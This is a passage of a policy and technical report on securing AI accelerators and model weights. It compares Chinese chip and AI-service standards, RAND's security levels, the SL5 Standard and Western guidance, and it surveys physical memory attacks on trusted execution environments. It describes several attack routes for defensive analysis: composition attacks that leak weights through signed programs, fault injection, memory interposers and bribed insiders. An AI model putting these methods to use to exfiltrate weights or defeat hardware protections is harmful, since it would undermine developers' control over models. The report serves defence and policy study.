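2. The provider supplies evidence for each "conforms" and reasons for the other results. If it does not conform, it can show that another measure is just as effective, or describe its plan for meeting the requirement later.
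3. The report gives an overall conclusion. The service fully meets the requirements if every result is "conforms" or "not applicable", and partially meets them if some provisions fail.
4. If the provider did the work itself, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance sign the report.

Results for recommended provisions do not affect the overall conclusion. Section 9.1 defines recommended provisions as those that use "should" or "should not", which includes the provision on secure boot.

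For example, suppose a company runs its chatbot on imported accelerators that do not support secure boot. It studies its supply and concludes that an export ban has made the accelerators impossible to replace. If it meets all the other requirements, its report would look like this:

| Provision | What the company found | Result | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess supply ("shall") | It has done the assessment, and the risk is high | Conforms | Counts towards "fully met" |
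| Secure boot ("should") | The chips do not support it | Does not conform | None |
| Backups ("shall") | It has backups and a recovery plan | Conforms | Counts towards "fully met" |

The company "fully meets" the requirements, although it cannot replace its chips or check their firmware at start-up. If it had secure boot but had never assessed its supply, it would only "partially" meet them. TC260-003 does not specify whether the regulator must refuse the filing of a company that only "partially" meets the requirements.

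The mandatory part of section 7(e) therefore requires only an assessment, not a secure supply, and it gives no method for the assessment. For training data, TC260-003 specifies a manual check of at least 4,000 random samples and a pass rate of 96%. For supply, it does not mention stocks, alternative suppliers or replacement times. Assessments could range from a map of the provider's dependencies, with a calculation of how long its spares would last, to a page of general assurances.

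### The clause disappears

TC260 then began to turn the document into a national standard. Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, explains that TC260's technical documents often fill a gap until a national standard is ready. The new standard was to be recommended (prefix GB/T) rather than mandatory (prefix GB).

The Standardization Administration of China's draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), appeared on 17 May 2024. It kept both parts of the clause in section 6(e), with the same "shall" and "should". It omitted only the closing phrase of the chip requirement, which gave the aim as a secure and trusted environment.

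Some people in the industry saw the clause as support for hardware security. *机密计算保障人工智能系统安全研究报告* (January 2025), a Chinese report on confidential computing, argued that the Basic Requirements reflected the idea that real security starts at the system layer.

Three months later, on 25 April 2025, the government issued the final standard without the clause. The standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

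| Requirement | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | Draft standard, May 2024 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the supply of chips, software, tools and computing power | Absent | Shall | Shall | Absent |
| Use chips that support secure boot | Absent | Should | Should | Absent |
| Separate the training and inference environments | Absent | Shall | Shall | Shall |
| Back up data, models, frameworks and tools | Absent | Shall | Shall | Shall |

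The two remaining measures do little to replace the deleted ones. Separating the computers that train a model from those that run it can limit a leak, but the provider may do this with software alone, on hardware it has never verified. Backups protect a provider that loses a file or a server, but they are of little use if it has no chips to run the restored model on.

The final standard also has new security requirements, but they concern software. Providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors. A model that runs on a user's own device needs a "security module", a set of software functions that filter the model's answers and keep logs.

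### Possible reasons for the deletion

The standard does not explain why the two requirements disappeared, and no official or drafter appears to have done so publicly. The explanations below are conjecture.

The drafters may have wanted to deal with chips in a separate standard. At least ten of the main drafters of GB/T 45654-2025 also worked on a standard for AI chips that came out seven months later, and Hao Chunliang is listed second in both. This could explain why secure boot was removed, but it does not explain why the supply assessment was, because the chip standard does not cover supply.

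Providers may also have found the clause impractical. A start-up that rents accelerators cannot easily inspect how they boot, and it may not know what spares the cloud company holds. TC260 organised trials in which companies assessed themselves against the draft, and SESEC expected the trials to reveal practical problems and prompt revisions. The drafters also relaxed other rules. Geopolitechs noted that the May 2024 draft no longer required companies that build on another developer's model to choose one registered with the authorities.

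A third possibility is that supply security was too hard to test. The final standard has an appendix that gives evaluators methods and expected results for judging whether a provider complies, and it is difficult to set a pass mark for the risk of an export ban. However, evaluators could have checked only that the provider had written an assessment, as they do for several other requirements.

The government may also have decided that it did not need chatbot companies to assess the chip supply, because it could influence that supply more directly, such as by limiting purchases of foreign chips.

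Impracticality seems the most likely reason, because it would explain both deletions and fits the other relaxations. But confirming this would require the trial results.

### A framework for computing platforms

China also has a security standard for AI computing platforms, the hardware and software on which people develop and run AI applications. GB/T 45958-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Security framework for artificial intelligence computing platform* (2025), is a recommended standard that took effect on 1 February 2026. SESEC's *China Advances Cybersecurity with Several New Standards and Revisions* lists it among seven cybersecurity standards approved on the same day.

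The framework sets out security functions for three layers of a platform: its resources, the scheduling of work, and support for applications. It also divides responsibility among the companies that provide the platform, the data, the model and the application. TC260-003 had made the service provider responsible for chips that often belonged to someone else. The framework's division is a sensible correction, because a platform's owner is in a much better position to check its firmware.

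None of the framework's chapter headings mentions supply continuity. The drafters did not write the framework to replace the deleted clause, since TC260 had published a draft for comment in May 2023 (Akin Gump, *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework*, 2023), nine months before TC260-003. Huawei, which makes AI chips and servers, is listed first among the organisations that drafted the final version.

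### The standard for data-centre accelerators

The most detailed Chinese requirements for AI chips are in T/CSAC 024-2025, the Cyber Security Association of China's *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers*. It is an association standard, so companies can choose whether to follow it. The association issued it on 28 November 2025, some months after Chinese regulators questioned NVIDIA about alleged backdoors, and it took effect on 28 May 2026. The AI chip designers Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame and T-Head helped write it.

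Eleven of the standard's 19 requirements use the Chinese word *ying* (应, "shall") and count towards conformity. The other eight use *yi* (宜, "should") and do not count, although a chip maker can volunteer to have them tested.

| Area | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A unique identifier | An identity certificate based on a hardware root of trust; resistance to side-channel attacks; resistance to fault injection |
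| Interfaces | A way to close debugging interfaces; no interface that bypasses security to reach the chip's memory; authentication for debugging and serial interfaces | None |
| Firmware | No serious flaw that has been public for more than six months, and a process for handling flaws; backup and recovery; verification of updates; anti-rollback | Secure boot; protection of the boot firmware while the chip is running |
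| Keys and cryptography | Secure storage on the chip for keys; cryptography that meets at least level 1 of a Chinese standard | None |
| Faults | Detection of power loss, broken links and damaged firmware, with an alert or a log entry | None |
| Data | None | A root key protected by hardware; encryption of models and data with keys derived from it; a TEE |

Secure boot is therefore still only a recommendation, as it was in TC260-003. A chip can conform even if it never checks its firmware at startup, as long as it checks updates before installing them. This leaves a gap, because an attacker may be able to bypass the update process, for example by using physical access to write altered firmware directly to the memory that stores it.

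The gap is wider on accelerators that load some of their firmware from the server each time they start, as NVIDIA's H100 does. The H100 checks this firmware at every start, but if a chip checked only firmware updates, the server's operator could alter the file between starts.

Even the recommended form of secure boot is looser than the usual one, because the chip may either stop or raise an alert when a check fails. The test for it is stricter. Evaluators tamper with the firmware and expect the chip not to start normally, so a chip that raised an alert and carried on would follow the recommendation but fail the test.

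The standard gives no reason for making secure boot optional. Huawei could probably have accepted a stricter rule, since its older Ascend 910A already ran only Huawei-signed firmware. Perhaps other makers' chips could not yet meet such a rule, or the drafters wanted a minimum that most Chinese chips could meet quickly.

The mandatory firmware requirements are still useful, especially those on anti-rollback and recovery. However, the six-month limit is generous. A chip can conform even if it has a serious flaw that has been public for five months, which gives attackers plenty of time to exploit it.

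The cryptography requirement could be an obstacle for foreign chips. The evaluator asks for a certificate from the testing centre of China's State Cryptography Administration, and a chip without one fails a mandatory item. An H100 has secure boot, an identity key and a TEE, but the standard only recommends these features, and they would not make up for a missing certificate. If Chinese buyers began to demand conformity, the standard could favour domestic chips, whether or not that was intended.

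### What the tests can show

Evaluators test most of the mandatory firmware items by imitating an attack or an accident:

- For update verification, they alter the firmware and try to install it. They also check that the maker releases its firmware with a digital signature or an equivalent proof of origin.
- For anti-rollback, they build firmware with a lower version number than the current one and try to install that.
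- For recovery, they simulate damage, for instance by cutting the power during an update, and see whether the chip repairs its firmware and starts normally.

To check that a chip follows the rule against bypasses, evaluators scan it for interfaces and try to extract data without authentication. This could reveal a debugging port that the maker forgot to close, but it is unlikely to reveal a dormant malicious circuit like A2.

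The two most demanding tests apply only to recommended items. The first is for fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage, clock frequency or temperature at a precise moment to cause an error, such as skipping a signature check. Evaluators make at least 10,000 attempts, and the chip fails if any of them gets past secure boot. The maker has to supply an accurate timing signal, so the evaluators can time the faults more precisely than most attackers could.

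A simple calculation shows what a pass means. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all 10,000 fail is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

A chip that an attack breaks about once in 3,300 attempts would therefore pass the test one time in 20. An attacker trying every ten seconds would break into it after about nine hours on average. The test can rule out chips that are easy to attack, but it cannot show that a chip would withstand a week of attempts by someone who owns it.

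The second test checks whether the chip leaks its root key through side channels. Evaluators take at least 100,000 measurements of the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it uses the key, and look for traces of the key. They need many measurements because the traces are usually much weaker than the random noise. Averaging reduces the noise by the square root of the number of measurements, or a factor of about 316 for 100,000. An attacker who took a million measurements could detect traces about a third as strong as the weakest the test can detect.

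Evaluators also review the maker's own evidence for both tests, including reports from government-accredited laboratories. The tests are serious, but a maker that expects its chip to fail can decline them and still conform to the standard.

### Stricter rules for confidential computing

Another association standard, the Global Computing Consortium's *Technical requirements and evaluation methods for confidential computing platform* (T/GCC 1005-2025), does make secure boot mandatory. It took effect on 17 October 2025. Huawei and the Chinese unit of the chip designer Arm were among its drafters.

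A platform that follows this standard starts from a hardware root of trust, checks the signature of every stage and stops if a check fails. It also measures its important firmware and software and produces signed attestation reports. These requirements are much closer to what TC260-003 had recommended than those of T/CSAC 024-2025 are.

The strict rules apply to the protected environment on the server's main processor. For accelerators and other attached devices, a root of trust and support for measurement or attestation are recommended but not required. An AI service may therefore run on a platform that meets every mandatory requirement and still send its model to an accelerator whose firmware cannot be verified. The connection between the processor and the accelerator must have encryption or access control, but this does not protect the model if the accelerator is compromised.

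The standard also includes a scoring system with a maximum of 126 points. Secure boot earns 6 points and attestation up to 10, while low performance losses on attached devices earn up to 15. An accelerator gets the top grade if confidential computing slows a model by no more than 15%, and the bottom grade if the loss exceeds 60%. There is no overall pass mark. A buyer who compares only the totals could choose a fast platform over one with better protection, so buyers should ask for the individual scores.

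### Supply in the AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework, a broader policy document that TC260 first published in September 2024, still covered supply continuity. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) includes supply-chain security in its summary of the risks. The English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) warns that some countries' technology barriers and export restrictions could disrupt the global supply chain on which the industry depends, interrupting the supply of chips, software and tools.

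TC260-003 had called for providers to assess continuity but did not name a cause of disruption. The framework's explanation is more openly political and clearly refers to American export controls. It is too narrow a basis for planning because it leaves out accidents and ordinary shortages.

The consultancy Asia Growth Partners writes in *AI safety governance framework* that companies need to monitor supply risks in chips, software, tools, computing power and data. This list is almost the same as the one in TC260-003, with data added. But China's framework is not law. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs calls the first version a "toolbox" whose main value was to prepare for more detailed rules.

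TC260 published version 2.0 in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found it more comprehensive and easier to act on than the first version. Carnegie highlighted its recommendation to establish a system for assessing AI safety, but added that the science of measuring safety is still immature, in China and elsewhere. These documents also provide no measure of supply.

### Binding force and evidence of compliance

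None of these documents is a mandatory national standard. GB/T 45654-2025 probably has the most influence in practice, because it was written to support filing, and a company that wants approval has good reason to follow the regulator's reference. The supply assessment had the same kind of influence while it was part of TC260-003. Now that it has been removed, a provider can follow GB/T 45654-2025 without assessing its supply or using chips with secure boot. Operators of critical infrastructure must still consider supply interruptions under the Cybersecurity Review Measures.

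The two association standards could become important if large cloud companies or government buyers included them in their contracts, but otherwise chip makers can ignore them. Several likely buyers, including Alibaba Cloud and China Mobile, helped write the standard for accelerators.

There is little public evidence of how well anyone has complied. Under TC260-003, providers sent their assessments to the regulator and did not have to publish them. They had to tell users about a service's limitations and the models behind it, but not about its chips or suppliers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the supply assessments of 2024 and 2025 were thorough, or whether any regulator questioned one. The accelerator standard does not require makers to publish their test results either.

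CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654-2025, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The same pressure would have made a supply assessment hard to keep up to date. A provider that moved its model to a different cloud company or a new type of accelerator would have had to redo much of it. TC260-003 required a new safety assessment after important changes to a model, but had no equivalent rule for a change of chips.

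## Requirements for protecting model weights in hardware, 2024–2026

In the United States, interest in secure AI hardware grew largely from the worry that someone would steal the weights of an advanced model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, cited reports that training GPT-4 had cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights could run such a model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Sella Nevo, who led the work, had thought it plausible that models would matter for national security within two years, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

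### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The experts estimated how likely each method was to succeed for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 (at most a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). RAND then defined five security levels, one for each class.

A defence generally belongs at the lowest level at which the attack it counters scores above 1. For example, training an agent to get a job at the company scores 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker and 3 for the fourth, so defences against it would start at level 4.

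| Level | Attackers it should stop | Hardware and supply measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Devices with a root of trust, such as a TPM |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Frequent updates, including firmware; security reviews of suppliers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Hardware only from makers that have passed a security review |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing; code audits for hardware; physical limits on outgoing data |
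| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept offline or in special tamper-resistant devices; formal verification of key hardware |

Boot integrity is required from the lowest security level because recent computers already have a root of trust. Their accelerators were not necessarily secure, however. In discussing SL4, RAND noted that network cards and GPUs were a particularly large gap in hardware auditing.

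SL4 is the first level to require confidential computing, and it sets three conditions. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attacks, which the GPU versions of 2024 did not. It must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it. It must also run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers, since a careless program inside the TEE could print the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

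RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time. One way to approach SL5 is to keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, but a model that serves the public needs those connections. RAND therefore suggested a new device modelled on the hardware security module, which stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them. The new device would hold the weights, run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware could not output the weights.

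RAND knew of no such device. The specification also needs revision, because it requires an enclosure that meets level 6 of FIPS 140-3, and that American standard for cryptographic equipment has only four levels.

The experts disagreed most about the top two levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest ones. The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and RAND presented all five levels as benchmarks rather than a standard.

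### OpenAI's call for trusted accelerators

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, published on 3 May 2024, proposed six security measures, beginning with trusted computing for accelerators. OpenAI explained that weights are harder to protect than other valuable secrets. The owner of a signing key can keep it offline most of the time, but a developer has to decrypt the weights and put them on connected machines before anyone can use the model.

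OpenAI wanted accelerators to have three properties:

1. A GPU can prove cryptographically that it is genuine and unaltered.
2. Weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the server or its storage gets only encrypted files.
3. Each GPU has its own cryptographic identity, so a developer can encrypt weights for particular GPUs. A stolen file would be useless on any others.

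NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs already provided the first property and part of the second, but the safety of the weights still depended on the TEE in the server's CPU.

OpenAI acknowledged that confidential computing on ordinary processors had suffered many vulnerabilities, and it did not expect GPUs to be flawless. It called the technology's success "far from given" and asked for investment in hardware and software. Its other proposals included stronger network isolation, AI-specific audits and research into remote "kill switches" that could cut off a data centre or wipe its data after a break-in.

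### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded a year earlier. The standard turns RAND's top security level into draft requirements. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, lists AI companies, data-centre operators and chip providers among the project's participants. The standard's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though this does not imply that they endorse everything in the document.

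In the standard, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attackers work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

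The standard's main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access, so it could run the model on a network with no outside connections. This avoids the difficulty OpenAI described, but it makes the standard little help for a public chatbot.

The isolated network contains "Weight Enclaves", smaller zones for the machines that handle the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only approved code and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave it.

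The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large American catalogue of security controls. Many controls in the catalogue have blanks, which an overlay fills in for a particular kind of system. Control SI-7(10), for example, requires an organisation to protect boot firmware, but lets it choose which components to cover and which mechanisms to use. Thiergart and colleagues specify AI accelerators in Weight Enclaves as the components, and signature checks and hardware-protected storage as the mechanisms. A company that already follows NIST's catalogue can see at once what SL5 would add. The edition that the SL5 Task Force updated in June 2026 has 43 controls.

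### What an accelerator would have to do

Five of the controls contain most of the requirements for trustworthy accelerators.

| Control | Requirement for accelerators |
|---|---|
| SI-7(9), boot process | Verify each start from a hardware root of trust, and store the measurements |
| SI-7(10), boot firmware | Accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker controls the whole server |
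| SI-7(15), code authentication | Check signatures on all code, including the small programs that carry out a model's operations |
| IA-3, device identity | Prove identity and configuration to a remote party; authenticate other accelerators without relying on the server |
| SR-9, tamper protection | Protect every part that holds unencrypted data, including the computing cores |

These requirements combine secure boot with measured boot and attestation. Thiergart and colleagues strongly emphasize firmware because it implements the other protections, so an attacker who could alter it could turn off memory isolation and attestation.

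The accelerator guidance does not mention anti-rollback, which is a surprising omission, because old, vulnerable firmware would still pass the signature check in SI-7(10).

Signing programs individually also leaves a subtler problem, which the standard calls a composition attack. Suppose an accelerator has two signed programs, one that copies a block of memory and another that sends a block of memory to the server as the model's answer. Both are harmless in normal use, but a malicious server could use the first to copy some of the weights and the second to send out the copy, all without running any unsigned code.

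Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could allow programs to run only in an approved order, as in the Ascend-CC prototype. Alternatively, developers could merge many small operations into a few larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. The second remedy needs no help from the chip maker, but it complicates the developers' work. The team does not yet know whether either would be practical for training or for research on a model's inner workings.

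The supply-chain requirements are less specific. Most refer to NIST SP 800-161, the American guidance on supply-chain risk. Companies should keep an inventory of suppliers, buy from several where possible, and pass their security requirements down to subcontractors. Where the market offers too few suppliers, as with accelerators, they should apply "compensating" measures, which the standard does not describe.

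For encrypted links between sites, the standard requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers, connected in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It has no similar rule for accelerators, whose firmware and identity depend on one manufacturer's keys. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has a stricter requirement, with two independent roots of trust.

### One accelerator from purchase to first use

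A company that followed the standard would buy an accelerator and put it into service in roughly these steps:

1. While the chip is still on the drawing board, the company tells the manufacturer which security features it needs and writes them into the contract (SA-4).
2. The company assesses the manufacturer, screens people who work on critical components and extends its requirements to subcontractors (SR-6, SA-21, SR-3(3)). The manufacturer guards against tampering throughout design and production (SR-9(1)).
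3. When the chips arrive, the company tests a sample before accepting the delivery. It checks that the server cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware (SR-5(2)).
4. Inspectors look for counterfeits and signs of tampering, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests (SR-10, SR-11).
5. Staff install the accelerator in a shielded rack inside a Weight Enclave. At least two authorised people must be present (SA-4, PE-2(3)).
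6. At first start, the accelerator verifies its firmware and records the measurements (SI-7(9), SI-7(10)).
7. A remote verifier checks the accelerator's signed report. Only then does the company send it the encrypted weights (IA-3).
8. The accelerator blocks the server's access to its memory before decrypting the weights. It runs only signed code, and it encrypts the results before letting the server in again (SC-8(1), SI-7(15)).

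The sample test in step 3 is good at finding a fault that every chip shares, such as a memory lock that does not work. It is much less likely to find a few chips that someone altered on the way. Suppose that an attacker has doctored 10 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000 and the company tests 100 at random. Each doctored chip has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so

chance of testing at least one = 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

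The company would have to test about 2,600 chips to raise this to 95%. Even then, a doctored chip could pass every test if its malicious circuit lay dormant, as A2 does. The inspection in step 4 might reveal an extra component on the board, but X-rays are unlikely to show a change to a few transistors in a modern chip.

### Why current accelerators fall short

Thiergart and colleagues found no commercial accelerator that met all these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs, but its memory isolation and code checks depend on the TEE in the server's main processor. The standard requires the accelerator to enforce both itself. Commercial designs also lack defences against composition attacks, and their threat models exclude physical attacks.

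Some of the missing features have to be built into the circuits, so a manufacturer cannot add them with a software update or after "tapeout", when it sends the finished design to the factory. According to the standard, such features take years to develop, so chips for 2028 would need them in designs that are already under way. Its list of open questions includes whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

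One secure type of accelerator would not be enough to protect the weights of a company that uses several. The weights are only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre that hold them, as elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

Most AI companies can only try to persuade chip makers to include security features, but OpenAI has started to design its own accelerators with Broadcom. It planned to deploy the first, Jalapeño, by the end of 2026. A company that designs its own chips can decide early which security features to include, although it still has to trust the factory.

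Governments could also help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in the United States. Thiergart and colleagues note that a government programme for trusted chip factories could be useful for some components, but private companies can use it only when they work for the government.

### What official texts require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has the closest connection to binding law. In it, companies promise to protect the weights of their most advanced models until they publish or delete the weights. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download.

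Each company chooses a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. This minimum roughly matches RAND's SL3, one level below the first that includes confidential computing. For weights in use, the code's appendix does suggest confidential computing with attested TEEs where appropriate, but a company may use another measure that achieves the same aim. It must explain its choice to the EU's AI Office and describe how far its security follows relevant guidance, for which the code gives RAND's report as an example.

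The code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to follow a year later. CSET thinks the code may influence expectations for advanced AI elsewhere.

In the United States, NIST's SP 800-53 contains the boot controls that the SL5 Standard uses, SI-7(9) and SI-7(10), but they are optional. Federal agencies must start from one of three baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and none includes either control. NIST is also writing overlays for AI systems, but its January 2026 outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) assumes the moderate baseline, so it also starts without verified boot.

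The American rules for national security systems, CNSSI 1253, are stricter. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the rules require boot integrity checks on every component that supports them, so an accelerator that cannot verify its firmware would be exempt.

ETSI, a European standards body, published a security baseline for AI in April 2025, building on a code the British government published that January. The baseline covers infrastructure and supply chains in general terms. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), American and British security agencies and their partners advised companies to isolate stored weights and consider hardware security modules. Neither document requires or recommends accelerators that verify their own firmware or attest to it.

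| Text | Verified boot on accelerators | Hardware attestation | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard v0.1 | Required | Required | No, it is a voluntary draft |
| EU code of practice | Absent | Suggested, as part of confidential computing | Only companies that sign; the law behind it is binding |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Optional | Optional | Federal agencies, which must apply a baseline |
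| CNSSI 1253 | Required if the component supports it | Not part of the boot rule | US national security systems |
| ETSI baseline | Absent | Absent | No |
| US and UK agency guidance | Absent | Absent | No |

A private AI developer can therefore follow any of these official texts except CNSSI 1253 without checking how its accelerators boot. China's voluntary standard for accelerators also only recommends secure boot. This gap is understandable, since a strict rule might leave developers with no chips they could legally use, but it also gives chip makers little reason to adopt secure boot quickly.

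### What AI companies have said they do

AI companies have said more about controlling access than about verifying accelerators. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company protects its research supercomputers. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists the main parts as a central identity system, role-based permissions, separate networks and a service that stores secret keys. These measures are sensible but belong mostly to RAND's lower security levels.

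OpenAI has since shown signs of wanting more security from its hardware. It advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to align new hardware with the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". According to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, has called for secure execution paths in processors and accelerators and for kill switches in AI clusters. These sources do not show which protections are already running in OpenAI's data centres.

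OpenAI acknowledges that some advanced models may be too risky for certain data centres it helps build abroad, and promises reviews before deployment. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, much as RAND had proposed.

Google uses its Titan chips to check servers' boot firmware. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run some form of confidential computing for AI in production. These services mainly protect users' data, but they also help protect the weights. The companies' announcements don't give outsiders enough detail to judge whether any company has reached SL4.

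### Stolen passwords and insiders

Many thieves would not attack firmware, because it is usually easier to steal an employee's password or bribe someone who already has access. A company that spends its security budget on special chips may neglect both risks.

RAND's scores give this objection some support. Against an average technology company with basic security, the experts gave bribery and extortion a 60–80% chance of success for the strongest attackers in the SL3 class, and more than 80% for those in the SL5 class. Employees may not even know they are being bribed. RAND describes how an attacker could pay an employee to try out a "demo product" that secretly gives the attacker access. Data-centre hardware also cannot protect weights stored elsewhere. *Security*, a talk on guarding closed models, says that some are still on researchers' laptops.

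Other thefts do not involve copying the weights. HiddenLayer's *NSPM-11 elevates AI security from best practice to national security requirement* reports that NSPM-11, an American national security memorandum, warns of distillation, which is training a new model on an existing model's answers. In a follow-up to its 2024 report, RAND says that the techniques behind advanced models are much harder to contain than the weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

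Supporters of hardware protection can answer that it also limits what a stolen password can do. If the decryption key goes only to an attested accelerator running approved code, an administrator's login is not enough to obtain readable weights. A physical limit on outgoing data also works regardless of whose password the thief has. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves the protected system each year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%. For a model of 1,000 gigabytes, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so

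time to copy the weights = 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 years

A thief might accept a compressed copy. If the model uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit version is a quarter of the size and would take five years to steal. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full file's size, which reduces the time to two years or less.

An output limit of 50 gigabytes a year would heavily restrict a public service. It allows about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens of plain text, while Asad and Grunseid got 1,772 tokens a second from a single GPU running a small model. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, and why the limits suit a model used mostly inside the company.

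Most companies should start with basic measures such as taking weights off laptops, which is cheaper than redesigning a chip and can happen much sooner. RAND generally recommends completing one security level before investing in the next. It makes an exception for companies that need to move up several levels within a few years, because they may have to start the slowest measures early. Secure accelerators are among the slowest, so a company that waited until it had fixed its password security could miss a generation of chips.

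Hardware still cannot stop every insider. Someone who can approve code for a Weight Enclave could approve a program that leaks the weights, and the accelerator would run it because its signature was valid. The SL5 Standard therefore requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, including at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents, and suggest governments may have to help.

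## Physical attacks on trusted hardware, 2024–2026

An insider can also attack a data centre's hardware directly, without stealing a password or approving malicious code. Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers published five attacks in which someone with physical access to a server defeated the trusted execution environment (TEE) in its main processor. Each attack needed at most about $1,000 of equipment.

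All five attacks go through the server's memory modules. A TEE encrypts the data it keeps there, but the data travels over wires outside the processor. In four, the researchers fitted an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its motherboard slot. The attacker must also control the server's operating system or hypervisor, but TEEs are supposed to withstand that.

### Five attacks through the memory

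DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is an older TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Memory | TEEs affected | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | DDR4 and DDR5 | AMD SEV-SNP | Under $10 | Access to protected memory; false attestation reports |
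| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Power to read and change protected memory |
| WireTap, autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Up to $1,000 | Attestation keys |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | On TDX, a victim's memory and false attestation reports |

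A computer learns how much memory it has from a record stored on each memory module. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) altered this record so that a module appeared larger than it was. Two addresses could then lead to the same place in memory, with the TEE guarding only one of them. The team could fake attestation reports and put a backdoor into any virtual machine that AMD's technology protected, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware fixes for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors and recommends memory modules that lock the record.

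Checking the memory at start-up does not stop Battering RAM, because its interposer behaves normally at first. Later, "with just a flip of a switch", it begins to redirect protected addresses, according to its creators at KU Leuven in Belgium and British universities (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

WireTap's interposer read memory traffic without altering it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to extract cryptographic keys from SGX, as Underhill reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (2025). Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, stresses that neither WireTap nor Battering RAM relied on a software bug or an exotic laboratory.

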